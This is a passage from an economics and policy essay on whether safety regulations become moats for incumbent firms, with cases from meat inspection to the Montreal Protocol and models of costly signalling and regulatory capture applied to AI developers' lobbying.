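The margarine act burdened a competing product, but meat inspection also bound the largest companies in the industry, which still came to support it. Armour, Swift and Morris, three Chicago firms that critics called the Beef Trust, slaughtered cattle centrally and sent the carcasses east in refrigerated railway cars. *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (Libecap, 1992) links the first Meat Inspection Act, of 1891, to local slaughterhouses that were losing business to these firms and to farmers who feared their market power. But the Chicago firms had their own reason to want inspection. Several European countries had banned American pork because it could carry trichinosis, a parasitic disease, and a government certificate might persuade them to lift the bans.

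*Playing the Defense* (Newman, 2024) describes how that law ended up helping the companies it was partly aimed at. Taxpayers paid for inspection, and the government spent most of the budget on large plants. The seal of approval let the Chicago packers charge slightly more than competitors without an inspector, though the packers lost money on every diseased animal that an inspector condemned.

In February 1906 Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about the Chicago slaughterhouses, and meat sales fell. President Theodore Roosevelt sent two officials, who reported rotten tables, bloody aprons and meat on floors where workers spat. The Department of Agriculture's own investigators accused Sinclair of deliberate misrepresentation. Newman trusts these investigators because a worse report could have brought their bureau a larger budget. But the bureau already inspected these plants, so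 it was also judging its own work. Law and Libecap note that cattle with tuberculosis also posed a growing danger to people. Sinclair probably exaggerated a real hazard.

Senator Albert Beveridge's bill, which the Senate passed in May, required strict inspection at the packers' expense. The packers' allies on the House Committee on Agriculture drafted a substitute that returned the cost to taxpayers. Thomas Wilson, who spoke for the packers, told the committee that the government could send any number of inspectors "provided we do not have to pay for them". He also complained that small firms without inspectors never lost money on condemned animals, and wanted Congress to end that advantage. The final act paid for inspection out of taxes and required it for all meat sold abroad or across state lines.

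The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that the big packers warmly supported regulation, especially when it mainly affected their small competitors. Newman largely shares Kolko's suspicion of the law but corrects him on the packers, who fought Beveridge's bill and praised the act only after they had changed it. Their statements from July 1906, read alone, would suggest that they had sponsored it.

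Small packers had to rebuild their plants and buy separate machines for products they had previously made on one. The department could also refuse to send an inspector to a plant it considered too small, and the plant then had to stop selling across state lines. Newman reports that the number of interstate packers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. The figure needs caution because he is a fellow of the Mises Institute, which campaigns for free markets, and because a packer who went back to selling within one state would disappear from the count without closing. The drop still suggests that the act made it much harder for small firms to compete nationally.

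The Chicago packers' share of federally inspected slaughter rose from 60% in 1908 to 69% in 1919, although wartime orders explain part of the rise. It had fallen to 58% by 1929. Refrigerated trucks had allowed slaughterhouses to move closer to the farms, and grocery chains had begun to buy directly from small packers. Newman accepts that federal regulation improved the quality of meat, but thinks that thorough cooking and private inspection could have achieved this more cheaply. Nobody has a good estimate of how many illnesses the act prevented.

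Public money helped the smaller developer in the imagined audit law, but here it put small packers at a disadvantage. The regulator in the audit law had to audit both companies, whereas the Department of Agriculture could decide that a small packer was not worth an inspector.

### Toys: independent tests and Mattel's own laboratories

In 2007 companies recalled a series of toys because they contained lead, which damages children's developing brains. Congress responded in August 2008 with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which set strict limits on lead and made manufacturers pay independent laboratories to test products for children aged 12 and under. Six of the recalled toys came from Mattel, the largest American toymaker, or its subsidiary Fisher-Price, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Third-party safety tests not required for Mattel*.

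The lead limits and the testing rule applied to everyone, but testing cost small makers more per toy. *Plastic Politics* (2009), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, put the cost at hundreds or even thousands of dollars for each model of toy. A test that costs 1,000 dollars adds five dollars to each toy in a batch of 200 and a tenth of a cent to each in a run of a million. The article pointed out that the rule treated people who made a few wooden toys like mass importers of plastic ones.

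In August 2009 Mattel won permission to use its own laboratories. The act allowed this if the laboratories were "firewalled", the Consumer Product Safety Commission's term for being protected from pressure by the rest of the company. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that the commission later voted unanimously to accept two more Mattel laboratories, and said the company had shown that they would protect consumers at least as well as an outside laboratory. Other manufacturers could apply on the same terms, but owning a laboratory would be worthwhile only for a company with enough products to keep it busy.

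This evidence shows that Mattel gained from how the commission applied the law, not that it had wanted the law. The exemption may have been technically sound, but it was an odd result for a law that Congress had passed partly because Mattel's own checks had failed.

In 2011 Congress eased testing rules for manufacturers with annual revenue of $1 million or less. If they made no more than 7,500 units of a product a year, they could show that it complied with several of the rules without an outside test. They still needed outside tests for the most serious dangers, such as lead paint and small parts that can choke a child. The commission had already postponed enforcement of some testing duties, so the worst that small toymakers feared in 2008 did not fully happen.

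Laboratories did not stay scarce either. When the commission announced its approval of four firewalled laboratories, it had recognised nearly 250 in all. It now lists more than 600, according to CPSC's *Initial Testing*.

The hazard was real, and a strict limit on lead clearly helps if companies obey it. How much the testing added is less clear. In its 2011 testing rule, the commission said that testing made dangerous products more likely to be caught before they reached the public and could reduce recalls. That expectation was reasonable, but it doesn't show that testing reduced children's exposure to lead.

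### Tobacco: regulation with the market leader's support

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, and other companies fought this to the Supreme Court, which ruled against the agency in March 2000. A month before the ruling, Philip Morris announced that it wanted the FDA to regulate tobacco. *Thank You for Regulating*, a law review article written before the eventual law passed, describes the confusion that followed. Some public health advocates thought the company had legitimate reasons, while cynics assumed it was acting out of self-interest.

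Convenience Store News' *Philip Morris Touts FDA Regulation of Cigarettes* reports that some Philip Morris executives had begun to wonder whether regulation might improve the company's image, prevent harsher measures later and strengthen its dominance over rivals. The company still opposed provisions in early bills that would have let the FDA order manufacturing changes, according to California Healthline's *Philip Morris Wants FDA Tobacco Regulation*.

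Health campaigners objected to those early bills too. In *If Philip Morris is Serious About…*, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids warned of loopholes for cigarettes that companies would market as less harmful. Companies had already marketed "light" cigarettes that way, and they turned out to be no safer. After years of negotiation, groups that had opposed the 2001 bills supported the later version, which gave the FDA stronger powers over product standards and health claims. Congress passed it in 2009 as the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act.

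Other cigarette companies were furious. An R.J. Reynolds spokesman called the bill "the most anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades" in *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire* (Convenience Store News). Reynolds had about 28% of the American market and Philip Morris about 51%, according to Investor's Business Daily. Limits on advertising favour a leader of that size because smokers already know its brand and competitors have fewer ways to win them over.

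The rules for new products also favoured companies already in the market. Cigarettes on sale on 15 February 2007 could stay on sale. The maker of a newer product had to show that it was substantially equivalent to one of those, or put it through a full review. Caution made sense for health reasons, because new products might attract people who would otherwise not smoke. But the rules exempted cigarettes known to be deadly from requirements that a less harmful new product would have had to meet.

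The FDA extended the rules to e-cigarettes in 2016. The first e-cigarette it authorised, in 2021, was an R.J. Reynolds product. The company had opposed the act but was large enough to get through the review.

The act banned cigarettes flavoured with fruit, sweets or cloves and exempted menthol, the only flavour with a large American market. The exemption protected American cigarette makers in general rather than Philip Morris in particular, since the leading menthol brand, Newport, belonged to a competitor, Lorillard. It did so at the expense of foreign makers, because most clove cigarettes came from Indonesia. Indonesia complained to the World Trade Organization and won in 2012. The FDA proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2022, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

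About a fifth of American adults smoked in 2009, and just over a tenth did by 2023. The act probably contributed, for instance by ending the "light" label, but its effect is hard to isolate. Smoking had been declining for decades, Congress had more than doubled the federal cigarette tax in 2009, and many smokers later switched to e-cigarettes.

### Ozone: a real hazard and a profitable remedy

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. Because chlorine acts as a catalyst, a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

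DuPont, the largest producer, owned more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but it opposed restrictions, and a spokesman said that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. Despite this opposition, consumer companies stopped using CFCs in spray cans, and the American government then banned them for most such uses.

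*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes what happened to DuPont's business afterwards. American producers had too much capacity, and CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat for over a decade. DuPont had identified some substitutes by the late 1970s, but customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were legal. In the early 1980s, new scientific reports lowered the predicted ozone loss to 2–4%, regulation became less likely, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes.

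In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists examined what would happen if CFC production kept growing, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Senior managers accepted their advice to stop that growth, and in September the company publicly supported international limits.

DuPont also had a commercial reason to change its mind. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as the two main CFCs. At five times the price, selling a fifth as much would bring in the same revenue, and few competitors had the engineering skill to make the substitutes. But nobody would buy them unless governments restricted the cheaper CFCs. DuPont also feared that without a treaty the United States would impose stricter limits alone, and its support depended on assurances that the treaty would give European producers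 no advantage.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. DuPont supported this but still denied that an immediate reduction was necessary. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* quotes a company statement that the science did "not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". In March 1988 an international panel that included a DuPont scientist reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. Within a week, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

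A DuPont executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial consequences during that week. That may well be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had effectively made the commercial decision two years earlier. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that DuPont had already introduced substitutes for some uses. By the end of 1989, its researchers had filed 20 patents for a new family of refrigerants, according to ACHR News' *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants*. DuPont also lobbied to strengthen the treaty (Smith, 1998), and in 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000.

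Small producers, especially in developing countries, lost the most, because they could not make the substitutes and governments refused to require DuPont and its peers to license the technology. But DuPont gained less than it had planned. Congress put a windfall tax on CFCs and restricted one group of substitutes that DuPont had hoped would meet up to 40% of the former demand. Electronics companies, which had bought the most profitable of DuPont's remaining CFCs to clean circuit boards, switched to water-based cleaning or found ways to do without cleaning. The treaty restricted harmful chemicals but did not require anyone to buy DuPont's replacements, so customers could find their own.

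The treaty greatly benefited the public. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018), it has halted 99% of the world's production of these chemicals. Less ozone would have let through more ultraviolet radiation, causing more skin cancer and cataracts. In its 2022 scientific assessment, the United Nations projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

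Maxwell and Briscoe think the treaty needed political will, scientific evidence and commercial incentives, and they recommend that environmentalists look for companies that would profit from a good rule. DuPont's profit motive very likely helped, though one case cannot prove that it was indispensable. A government that doubts whether industry can do without a chemical will find a ban easier to support when the largest producer says that replacements are coming.

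### The five cases side by side

| Law | Real hazard? | Advantage to incumbents? | Who lost | Public benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oleomargarine Act, 1886 | Fraud, yes; danger to health, unproven | Yes, large: tax and fees on a competing product | Margarine makers, small grocers, poorer households | Better labelling, at a high cost to consumers |
| Meat Inspection Act, 1906 | Yes, though probably exaggerated | Yes: free inspection, mostly for large plants | Small packers selling across state lines | Probably better meat; no reliable estimate |
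| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes, worldwide | Yes, but less than DuPont had planned | Small CFC producers, especially in developing countries | Very large |
| Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, 2008 | Yes | Some: company laboratories allowed | Small toymakers, until Congress gave relief | Stricter lead limits; effect of testing unmeasured |
| Tobacco Control Act, 2009 | Yes, very large | Yes: limits on advertising and new products | Smaller brands, new products, clove importers | Probable, but hard to separate from other causes |

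Incumbents gained something in every case, while the public benefit ranged from slight to enormous. A legislator can therefore learn little about whether a safety law is worth passing from the fact that a company profits from it, and can learn more from the evidence for the hazard. Butter producers made the health case against margarine themselves, but university chemists and government scientists discovered the damage to the ozone layer while DuPont was still defending CFCs. Much of the evidence about dangerous AI models comes from the companies that built them, so independent tests matter more for AI than they did for CFCs.

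All five cases are in the table because established companies helped to shape the law or its enforcement and benefited from it, so the entries in the third column result from the selection and cannot show how often safety laws turn into moats. The table also cannot show whether laws turn out worse when incumbents support them. That would require a list of all the safety bills in several industries, including those that failed and those that legislators passed over the incumbents' objections. Such a list would include the American ban on CFCs in spray cans. DuPont fought the ban and lost business to European producers because of it, but the ban reduced the use of chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

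## What a firm's conduct reveals about its motives

DuPont opposed limits on CFCs while the limits threatened its sales, and supported them in 1986, when it expected to profit from substitutes. By then the evidence of damage to the ozone layer had also become much stronger, so a company that cared about the ozone layer and one that cared only about profit might have changed sides in the same year. When a good safety rule also favours the firm that asks for it, the firm's support doesn't show whether it is sincere, because an opportunist would support the rule too.

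### How far support should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, shows how little such support proves. Call a firm sincere if it would want the rule even at a loss to itself, and an opportunist if it wants the rule only for commercial advantage. Suppose a legislator thinks the two equally likely. The rule is sensible and happens to favour the firm, so the legislator expects a sincere firm to support it with a probability of 90% and an opportunist with a probability of 80%. Once the firm announces its support, the probability that it is sincere becomes

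$$P(\text{sincere}\mid\text{support}) = \frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.8}\approx 0.53.$$

The legislator's estimate has moved from 50% to 53%. Further speeches would barely change it, because a firm that makes one will probably make the others too, whatever its motive.

Now suppose the firm does something expensive, such as delaying a profitable product for six months to finish safety tests. If half of sincere firms would do this but only one opportunist in ten, the same formula gives

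$$P(\text{sincere}\mid\text{delay}) = \frac{0.5\times 0.5}{0.5\times 0.5+0.5\times 0.1}\approx 0.83.$$

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, which is 9 to 8 for the announcement and 5 to 1 for the delay. An act that many sincere firms would never take can still be strong evidence of sincerity if hardly any opportunists would take it.

These percentages are judgements, and people who disagree about a company's sincerity often disagree about the percentages too. A critic might think that 40% of opportunists would have delayed the product, perhaps because it was not ready anyway. That critic's confidence in the firm would rise only from 50% to 56%. Someone who accepts the original likelihoods but starts with 20% confidence would also end up at 56%.

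If the firm releases its product on time, that is also evidence, and the legislator's belief that the firm is sincere falls from 50% to 36%. David Sacks's challenge to AI developers to slow down on their own rests on this reasoning. But the inference works only if many sincere firms would slow down alone, and a sincere firm might expect to lose the market to less careful competitors if it did. If 15% of sincere firms and 10% of opportunists would slow down alone, releasing on time lowers the belief only from 50% to 49%.

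Real companies have mixed motives, and their executives may disagree. The calculation is still useful if "sincere" means that the company would keep supporting the rule after it stopped being profitable, which is also what a legislator most needs to predict.

### Acts that an opportunist would find too expensive

A costly signal is an act that reveals a firm's motive because a firm without that motive would find it too expensive. The idea comes from the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which examines employers who cannot tell which applicants are productive. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. Getting $y$ units of education costs the less productive workers $y$ and the more productive ones, who find studying easier, $y/2$. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ units of education and 1 to everyone else.

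Education then raises a worker's pay by 1. The less productive workers will not study if the required level of education, $y^*$, is more than 1, and the more productive will study as long as $y^*/2$ is less than 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even if the education teaches nothing useful.

With safety, a sacrifice may cost both kinds of firm the same amount of money, but the sincere firm also values the safety it buys. Let $c$ be the net cost of the act, $B$ the commercial value of being believed by legislators, and $v$ the value that a sincere firm places on the safety itself. The opportunist refuses if $c$ is greater than $B$, and the sincere firm goes ahead if $c$ is less than $B+v$. The act separates them only when

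$$B < c < B+v.$$

If $B$ is 100 million dollars and $v$ is 150 million, the act has to cost between 100 and 250 million, because both firms would do anything cheaper and neither would do anything more expensive.

Restraint reveals less about a firm's motives if it brings in money from elsewhere. Suppose a delay costs 140 million dollars in sales, but the firm's reputation for caution attracts 60 million dollars of business from banks and hospitals. The net cost falls to 80 million dollars, and if the new business exceeded the lost sales, an opportunist would delay too. The same applies if engineers accept lower pay to work for a company they consider responsible, or if investors pay more for its shares. These rewards may still be good for safety, since they encourage caution.

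A market leader also risks less by holding back. A company a year ahead of its competitors can wait three months and lose few customers, while a challenger that waits may lose its only chance to catch up. A delay by the leader is therefore weaker evidence of a genuine safety motive than the same delay by a challenger.

A firm's potential gain from being believed also matters. If a law's protection from competition would be worth two billion dollars to a company, then $B$ is far above 100 million, and giving up 140 million to look trustworthy is a sensible investment. Observers should therefore compare a sacrifice with the potential gain, but they tend to ask only whether it was large. A small firm may be sincere and still be unable to afford any act expensive enough to convince people.

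### Five tests of conduct

Outsiders seldom know $B$, $c$ or $v$, so they have to look for situations in which the two kinds of firm would probably behave differently. One is the period before a rule exists, when a firm that adopts a precaution pays a cost that its rivals can still avoid. Early adoption can mislead, though, if the precaution was convenient or the firm expects legislators to make its own practice the legal standard. Consumer companies, for example, stopped using CFCs in spray cans before the American ban, but their customers had begun to worry about the ozone layer. It helps to watch whether a company keeps the precaution after a competitor starts to gain on it.

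Another test is whether a firm's private lobbying matches its public statements. The Chicago meat packers, for example, praised federal inspection after fighting the Senate's bill. Records of private lobbying are hard to obtain. American lobbying disclosures list the bills a company lobbied on and how much it spent, but not what it asked for.

A mismatch between a company's public position and its private lobbying does not always show insincerity. A company may sincerely want a law on incident reports and still tell legislators in private that a 24-hour deadline is unworkable. Conversely, a company whose own record looks consistent may have left the embarrassing requests to its trade association.

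A firm's motives are easiest to judge when a rule that used to help it begins to hurt it, or the reverse, because a firm seeking advantage would then have reason to change its position, while one concerned about safety would not. If an AI developer calls for strict duties on large companies while it is small and still wants them after it has grown large, its earlier support looks more sincere. The test can mislead when the evidence of danger changes at the same time, as it did for DuPont. A firm may also keep a position because abandoning it would be embarrassing.

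Philip Morris's motive is easier to judge than DuPont's. When the company switched from fighting FDA regulation to asking for it, the evidence that smoking kills had long been overwhelming, but its legal and political position had changed a great deal. This fits a commercial motive better than a sudden concern for health.

How a firm responds to amendments that favour it can help reveal its motives. A firm that asks legislators to delete an exemption written for its benefit gives up something specific, and outsiders can often estimate its value. This evidence is strongest when the firm's opposition could change the outcome, because a company can safely denounce a favourable amendment that is certain to pass. A company might also give up a small advantage to protect a larger one elsewhere in the bill. Accepting a favour proves less than refusing one. For example, when Mattel applied to use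 its own testing laboratories, it may have honestly believed that they were as good as independent ones.

Finally, people sometimes cite support from groups with no stake in the industry as evidence of a firm's motives. Health groups that had opposed the tobacco bills of 2001 later supported a stronger version. Their support was good evidence that the bill had improved, but it showed almost nothing about Philip Morris's motives, just as the Baptists' sincerity in Yandle's story did not make the bootleggers any less mercenary. Independent support is only indirect evidence of motive, because a sincere firm has little reason to want a rule that disinterested experts think is useless. It misleads when the supporters are less independent than they seem, for instance because the company funds their research.

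When a firm passes several tests, the evidence accumulates only if the results are independent. Two independent acts with a likelihood ratio of 5 to 1 each combine to 25 to 1, which moves a belief from 50% to 96%. If both acts were easy for the firm for the same reason, such as a comfortable lead over competitors, the second adds very little evidence.

### What it takes to prove capture

A legislator can act on a probability of 83%. A critic who says that an industry has captured its regulator is making a stronger claim, which needs more than evidence of motive. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set out a standard of proof for it. Like Wei and colleagues, they require both harm to the public interest and industry influence, but the shift must also be consistent or repeated, and the industry must intend it. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore establish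 three things:

- what the public interest required, in terms specific enough for someone to show that they are wrong;
- that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The public interest requirement is the hardest to satisfy for AI, where experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues named 14 different goals for regulation. Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has suggested in ProMarket that researchers can take the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed and that the courts have upheld if anyone challenged them. They can then ask whether special interests have moved policy away from the statutes' purpose. This works well when an agency neglects its duties, but it doesn't help if the industry shaped the statute itself, as critics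 of AI developers fear.

Motive and benefit do not prove capture on their own. Carpenter and Moss compare them to a quarrel between a father and son a few days before the father was murdered. The quarrel makes the son a suspect, but no court would convict him on it alone. They apply the same caution to Richard Olney's 1892 letter, in which he predicted that the railroad commission would increasingly side with the railroads. Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof of capture, but it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected.

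Few cases meet the whole standard. Carpenter and Moss think the closest American example is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the airline business until Congress abolished it. In 1975 a Justice Department official told a Senate hearing that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion in favour of the companies they regulated. Even in the airline case, Carpenter and Moss consider the proof of industry intent and action incomplete.

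Carpenter and Moss accept that such a high standard of proof may lead researchers to miss real capture, but they believe that people currently allege it far too often. That choice seems reasonable for a historian with access to the archives, but a legislator who waited for the same proof would usually wait until the law had been in force for years and somebody had released the correspondence. Carpenter and Moss recognise that citizens and policymakers will almost always have to decide on inconclusive evidence.

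Under this standard, critics of a pending AI bill can only predict regulatory capture, because no policy has shifted yet. They can strengthen the prediction by saying what a better bill would contain and which of the company's requests made the actual one worse.

### Favouring established firms without being captured

Stigler recommended inferring a regulation's true purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) uses a mathematical model to show why this can go wrong. The regulator in the model takes no bribes and gives no weight to a company's political influence, but still treats established companies better than newcomers.

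The regulator has to decide when to approve a new drug. While it waits, trials accumulate, and the harm it has observed by time $t$ is

$$X(t)=\mu t+\sigma z(t),$$

where $\mu$ is the drug's true danger and the second term is chance. Waiting improves the regulator's estimate of $\mu$, but it also angers patients who want the drug. If the regulator approves a dangerous drug, its reputation suffers, and a recall would not repair the damage. It therefore approves a drug only when the estimated danger falls below a limit. The limit is stricter while the regulator is still very uncertain, because it can then learn more by waiting.

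Its remaining uncertainty is

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{1/V+t/\sigma^2},$$

where $V$ is the uncertainty it had before the review began. Part of $V$ comes from differences between drugs, and the rest from differences between companies, some of which make safer products than others. In the model, the uncertainty about a company is 1 for a newcomer and falls to $1/(1+M)$ once the regulator has approved $M$ of its drugs, if no others are pending.

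Suppose the differences between drugs also contribute 1 to $V$, and each year of review adds 1 to $t/\sigma^2$. Then $V$ is 2 for a newcomer and 1.25 for a company with three approved drugs. After a year of review, the regulator's uncertainty about the established company's drug is $1/(0.8+1)$, or about 0.56. The regulator needs 1.3 years to become equally certain about the newcomer's drug, even though nobody has lobbied for the extra months and the two drugs may be equally safe.

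A familiar company with a below-average safety record can still get faster approval than an unknown one, provided the record is not too bad and the approval comes early in the review. Delay also hurts a small company more than a large one, even when both wait equally long, because the small one may run out of money.

The model also gives a separate advantage to whoever enters a market first. In the model, patients press the regulator hard when they have no treatment and stop once they have one. If a disease has 100,000 patients and the first drug cures 60% of them, approving it satisfies 60,000 people. A second drug that cures 80% would help only 32,000 of the remaining 40,000, so the regulator has less reason to hurry, even though the drug is better. (The full model also counts drugs that the regulator expects to receive later.) Large companies benefit from this if they tend to reach new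 markets first.

Carpenter proposes ways to distinguish this honest favouritism from capture. If large firms get quicker approvals only because the regulator has seen more of their products, their advantage should shrink or disappear when researchers compare firms with the same number of past applications, but under capture it should remain. If the favouritism is honest, the advantage of early entrants should also depend on how well patients have organised, whereas under capture it should depend on how well producers have organised.

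He cites a 1997 study by Mary Olson, who found that drug companies with more employees, more research and more applications received faster approvals. Olson interpreted these characteristics as signs of quality that a rational regulator would use. Her results fit his model, but approval times alone cannot rule out capture.

The model shows that favouritism can arise without capture, which is enough to refute Stigler's rule of inference. How often this happens is an empirical question, and Carpenter expects capture and this kind of favouritism to reinforce each other, because political influence increases the advantage of entering first. If a government licensed frontier AI models, its officials would probably understand the companies they already dealt with better than they understood newcomers. Quick approvals for those companies would therefore be poor evidence of corruption, but they would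 still be a barrier to newcomers, so the regulator might need to assign extra staff to first-time applicants.

### Reading a rule's effect from share prices

Approval times measure how an agency treats firms. To find out whether a rule makes those firms richer, economists have often looked at stock prices. Chicago Booth's *How Eugene F. Fama Has Left His Mark on Industrial Organization* explains the reasoning for mergers. When companies announce a merger, their rivals' shares should rise if investors expect it to raise prices across the industry, and fall if they expect it to create a more efficient competitor. Likewise, if a safety rule works as a moat, the shares of the firms it protects should rise when the rule becomes more likely to be adopted.

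The researcher first estimates how a share normally moves with the market, then calculates the part of its return that the market does not explain:

$$AR = R-(\hat\alpha+\hat\beta R_m).$$

Here $R$ is the share's return on the day of the news, $R_m$ is the market's return that day, and $\hat\alpha$ and $\hat\beta$ are estimates from the share's earlier returns. If a share usually matches the market but falls 4% on a day when the market falls 1%, its abnormal return is −3%.

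The best-known dispute over this method concerns cotton dust, which causes byssinosis, a lung disease, in textile workers. In June 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited the dust in textile mills. Industry representatives challenged the standard, according to Judge Bazelon's appeal court opinion. They lost in the Supreme Court on 17 June 1981. The court held that the law required protection "to the extent feasible" and did not require OSHA to weigh costs against benefits, according to Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *American Textile Mfrs. Inst., Inc. v. Donovan* (1981).

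Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, found that larger cotton firms gained an advantage from a rule their industry fought all the way to the Supreme Court, even though an industry that fights a rule that far presumably expects the rule to hurt it. The advantage would fit the theory of raising rivals' costs if large mills could install ventilation and new machinery at a lower cost per yard of cloth than small ones.

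Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, examined textile firms' share prices around the major events in the standard's development. No single event had a statistically significant effect. Taken together, the price changes suggested that investors expected the standard either to harm the industry or to make no difference, and that the larger cotton firms had no advantage. The best estimate of cotton firms' loss was about 23% of their market value, but this is very uncertain, and the results are also compatible with an insignificant loss.

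Such studies can disagree because news rarely arrives all at once. Suppose a standard will cost a firm 10% of its value, and investors already see an 80% chance that the court will uphold it. Most of the loss is in the share price before the ruling, so a decision to uphold the standard lowers the price by only about 2%. Textile shares can easily move that much for other reasons. The result therefore depends on which dates and firms a researcher chooses, and Chicago Booth also treats the definition of the event as a weakness of the method. Hughes and colleagues combined several events, so their result depends less on any one date, which is a reason to prefer it.

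Share prices that do not fall are also hard to interpret. *The Impact of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990* studied 35 electricity companies whose power plants faced the first phase of new pollution limits. Their shares did not noticeably fall after President George H. W. Bush announced his proposals in June 1989. Investors may have thought that the limits would cost little or that customers would pay for them. Or they may have thought that competitors would suffer more, which is the only one of these explanations that would make the limits a moat.

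The method is further limited for AI because it needs publicly traded shares, and the share price of a company like Google or Microsoft reflects many businesses besides AI models.

### When firms come to like a rule they fought

After the ruling, Viscusi (1984) found in *Cotton dust regulation* that the cotton dust standard had improved workers' health at a much lower cost than expected, though he thought the cost still far exceeded the value of the results. He added that large firms now seemed to have an interest in keeping the standard as it was. In 1992 he attributed their silence on the standard to the expense of compliance, which discouraged new firms from entering the industry.

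Carpenter and Moss use this as an example of diagnosing capture too quickly. The standard might have survived because the public supported it, because American institutions make any law hard to change, or because of inertia. Viscusi's explanation was plausible, but he had not ruled out the others.

He could have been right about the firms' interest in 1992 without contradicting the losses that Hughes and colleagues estimated. Suppose a mill spends 10 million dollars on cleaner machinery to meet a standard, and the standard then keeps out a competitor who would have cost it 6 million. The standard leaves the mill 4 million worse off, so the mill had good reason to challenge it in court. But once the mill has bought the machinery, repeal would not return the 10 million and would let the competitor in. Repeal would now cost the mill 6 million, so it has good reason to defend the standard.

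An incumbent can therefore oppose a rule honestly, lose, and later defend it for purely commercial reasons, without having planned a moat. This complicates the test of whether a firm holds its position when the commercial effect changes. It also makes a firm's attitude to an old rule poor evidence of who originally wanted it.

### Whether motive matters once the effect is known

Cotton workers had little reason to care why large mills defended the standard. Public Citizen, a campaign group that favours strict regulation, cites a government estimate of 51,290 cases of byssinosis in 1978, which officials expected the rule to reduce to 29,245. A study in 1983 found only 1,710. Different methods of counting may explain some of the drop, but Viscusi, who criticised the rule's cost, also found that it had improved workers' health. If a rule prevents disease at an acceptable cost, repealing it because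 a sponsor was greedy would harm the people it protects.

A founder who sincerely fears AI might still propose a licence that no newcomer can afford, and it would keep newcomers out regardless of the founder's intentions. The survey *Is environmental regulation bad for competition?* concludes that environmental rules can favour large firms and discourage entry by themselves, and that incumbents can also use them to discourage entry deliberately. Legislators need to repair the damage to competition in both cases, and they can learn more about that damage from the text of the rule than from the sponsor's character.

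Carpenter and Moss give another reason to focus on effects. They distinguish weak capture, in which industry influence reduces a regulation's benefits but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or completely replaced. Proof that a company twisted a rule is therefore not enough to decide what to do about it. If the capture is weak, removing the clauses the company inserted will usually be better than repealing the law.

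This position is hard to apply because legislators rarely know a law's effects when they vote. Much of a safety law's content comes later, when officials write technical standards, choose auditors and decide which violations to pursue. The firm that backed the law will take part in all of this. An opportunistic firm will probably press for the version that hurts its rivals, while a sincere one is more likely to accept a correction that costs it money. Judging the firm's motive therefore helps predict effects that nobody can yet measure.

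Motive also affects how far officials can trust what a company tells them. When developers hold most of the evidence about their own models, a regulator depends on them to report results that might delay a release. A company that wants the rule to work has a reason to volunteer an alarming test result, while one that wanted only protection from competitors has a reason to describe it as vaguely as the law allows. Inspections can reduce this difference but not eliminate it, because inspectors can't see everything.

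A sponsor's motive therefore matters more when the law leaves the sponsor more discretion. Suppose a rule is worth 100 to the public if officials apply it as intended, and does 50 of harm if the sponsor later bends it. The chance of bending is 10% with a sincere sponsor, whose leadership might change, and 60% with an opportunist. The rule's expected value is then 85 with the sincere sponsor and 10 with the opportunist, so legislators would benefit greatly from knowing which one they have.

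The legislators could add a safeguard, such as independent funding for the regulator, that costs 10 and lowers the chance of bending to 5% with the sincere sponsor and 10% with the opportunist. The rule's expected value is then 82.5 with the sincere sponsor and 75 with the opportunist. The safeguard slightly lowers the rule's value if the sponsor is sincere, but it makes the rule worth having either way. At 53% confidence that the sponsor is sincere, the rule is worth about 79 with the safeguard and 50 without it. At 83%, after a convincing costly act, it is worth about 81 with the safeguard and 73 without it. The legislators should leave the safeguard out only if they are more than 96% sure that the sponsor is sincere.

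## What AI developers said in public and lobbied for

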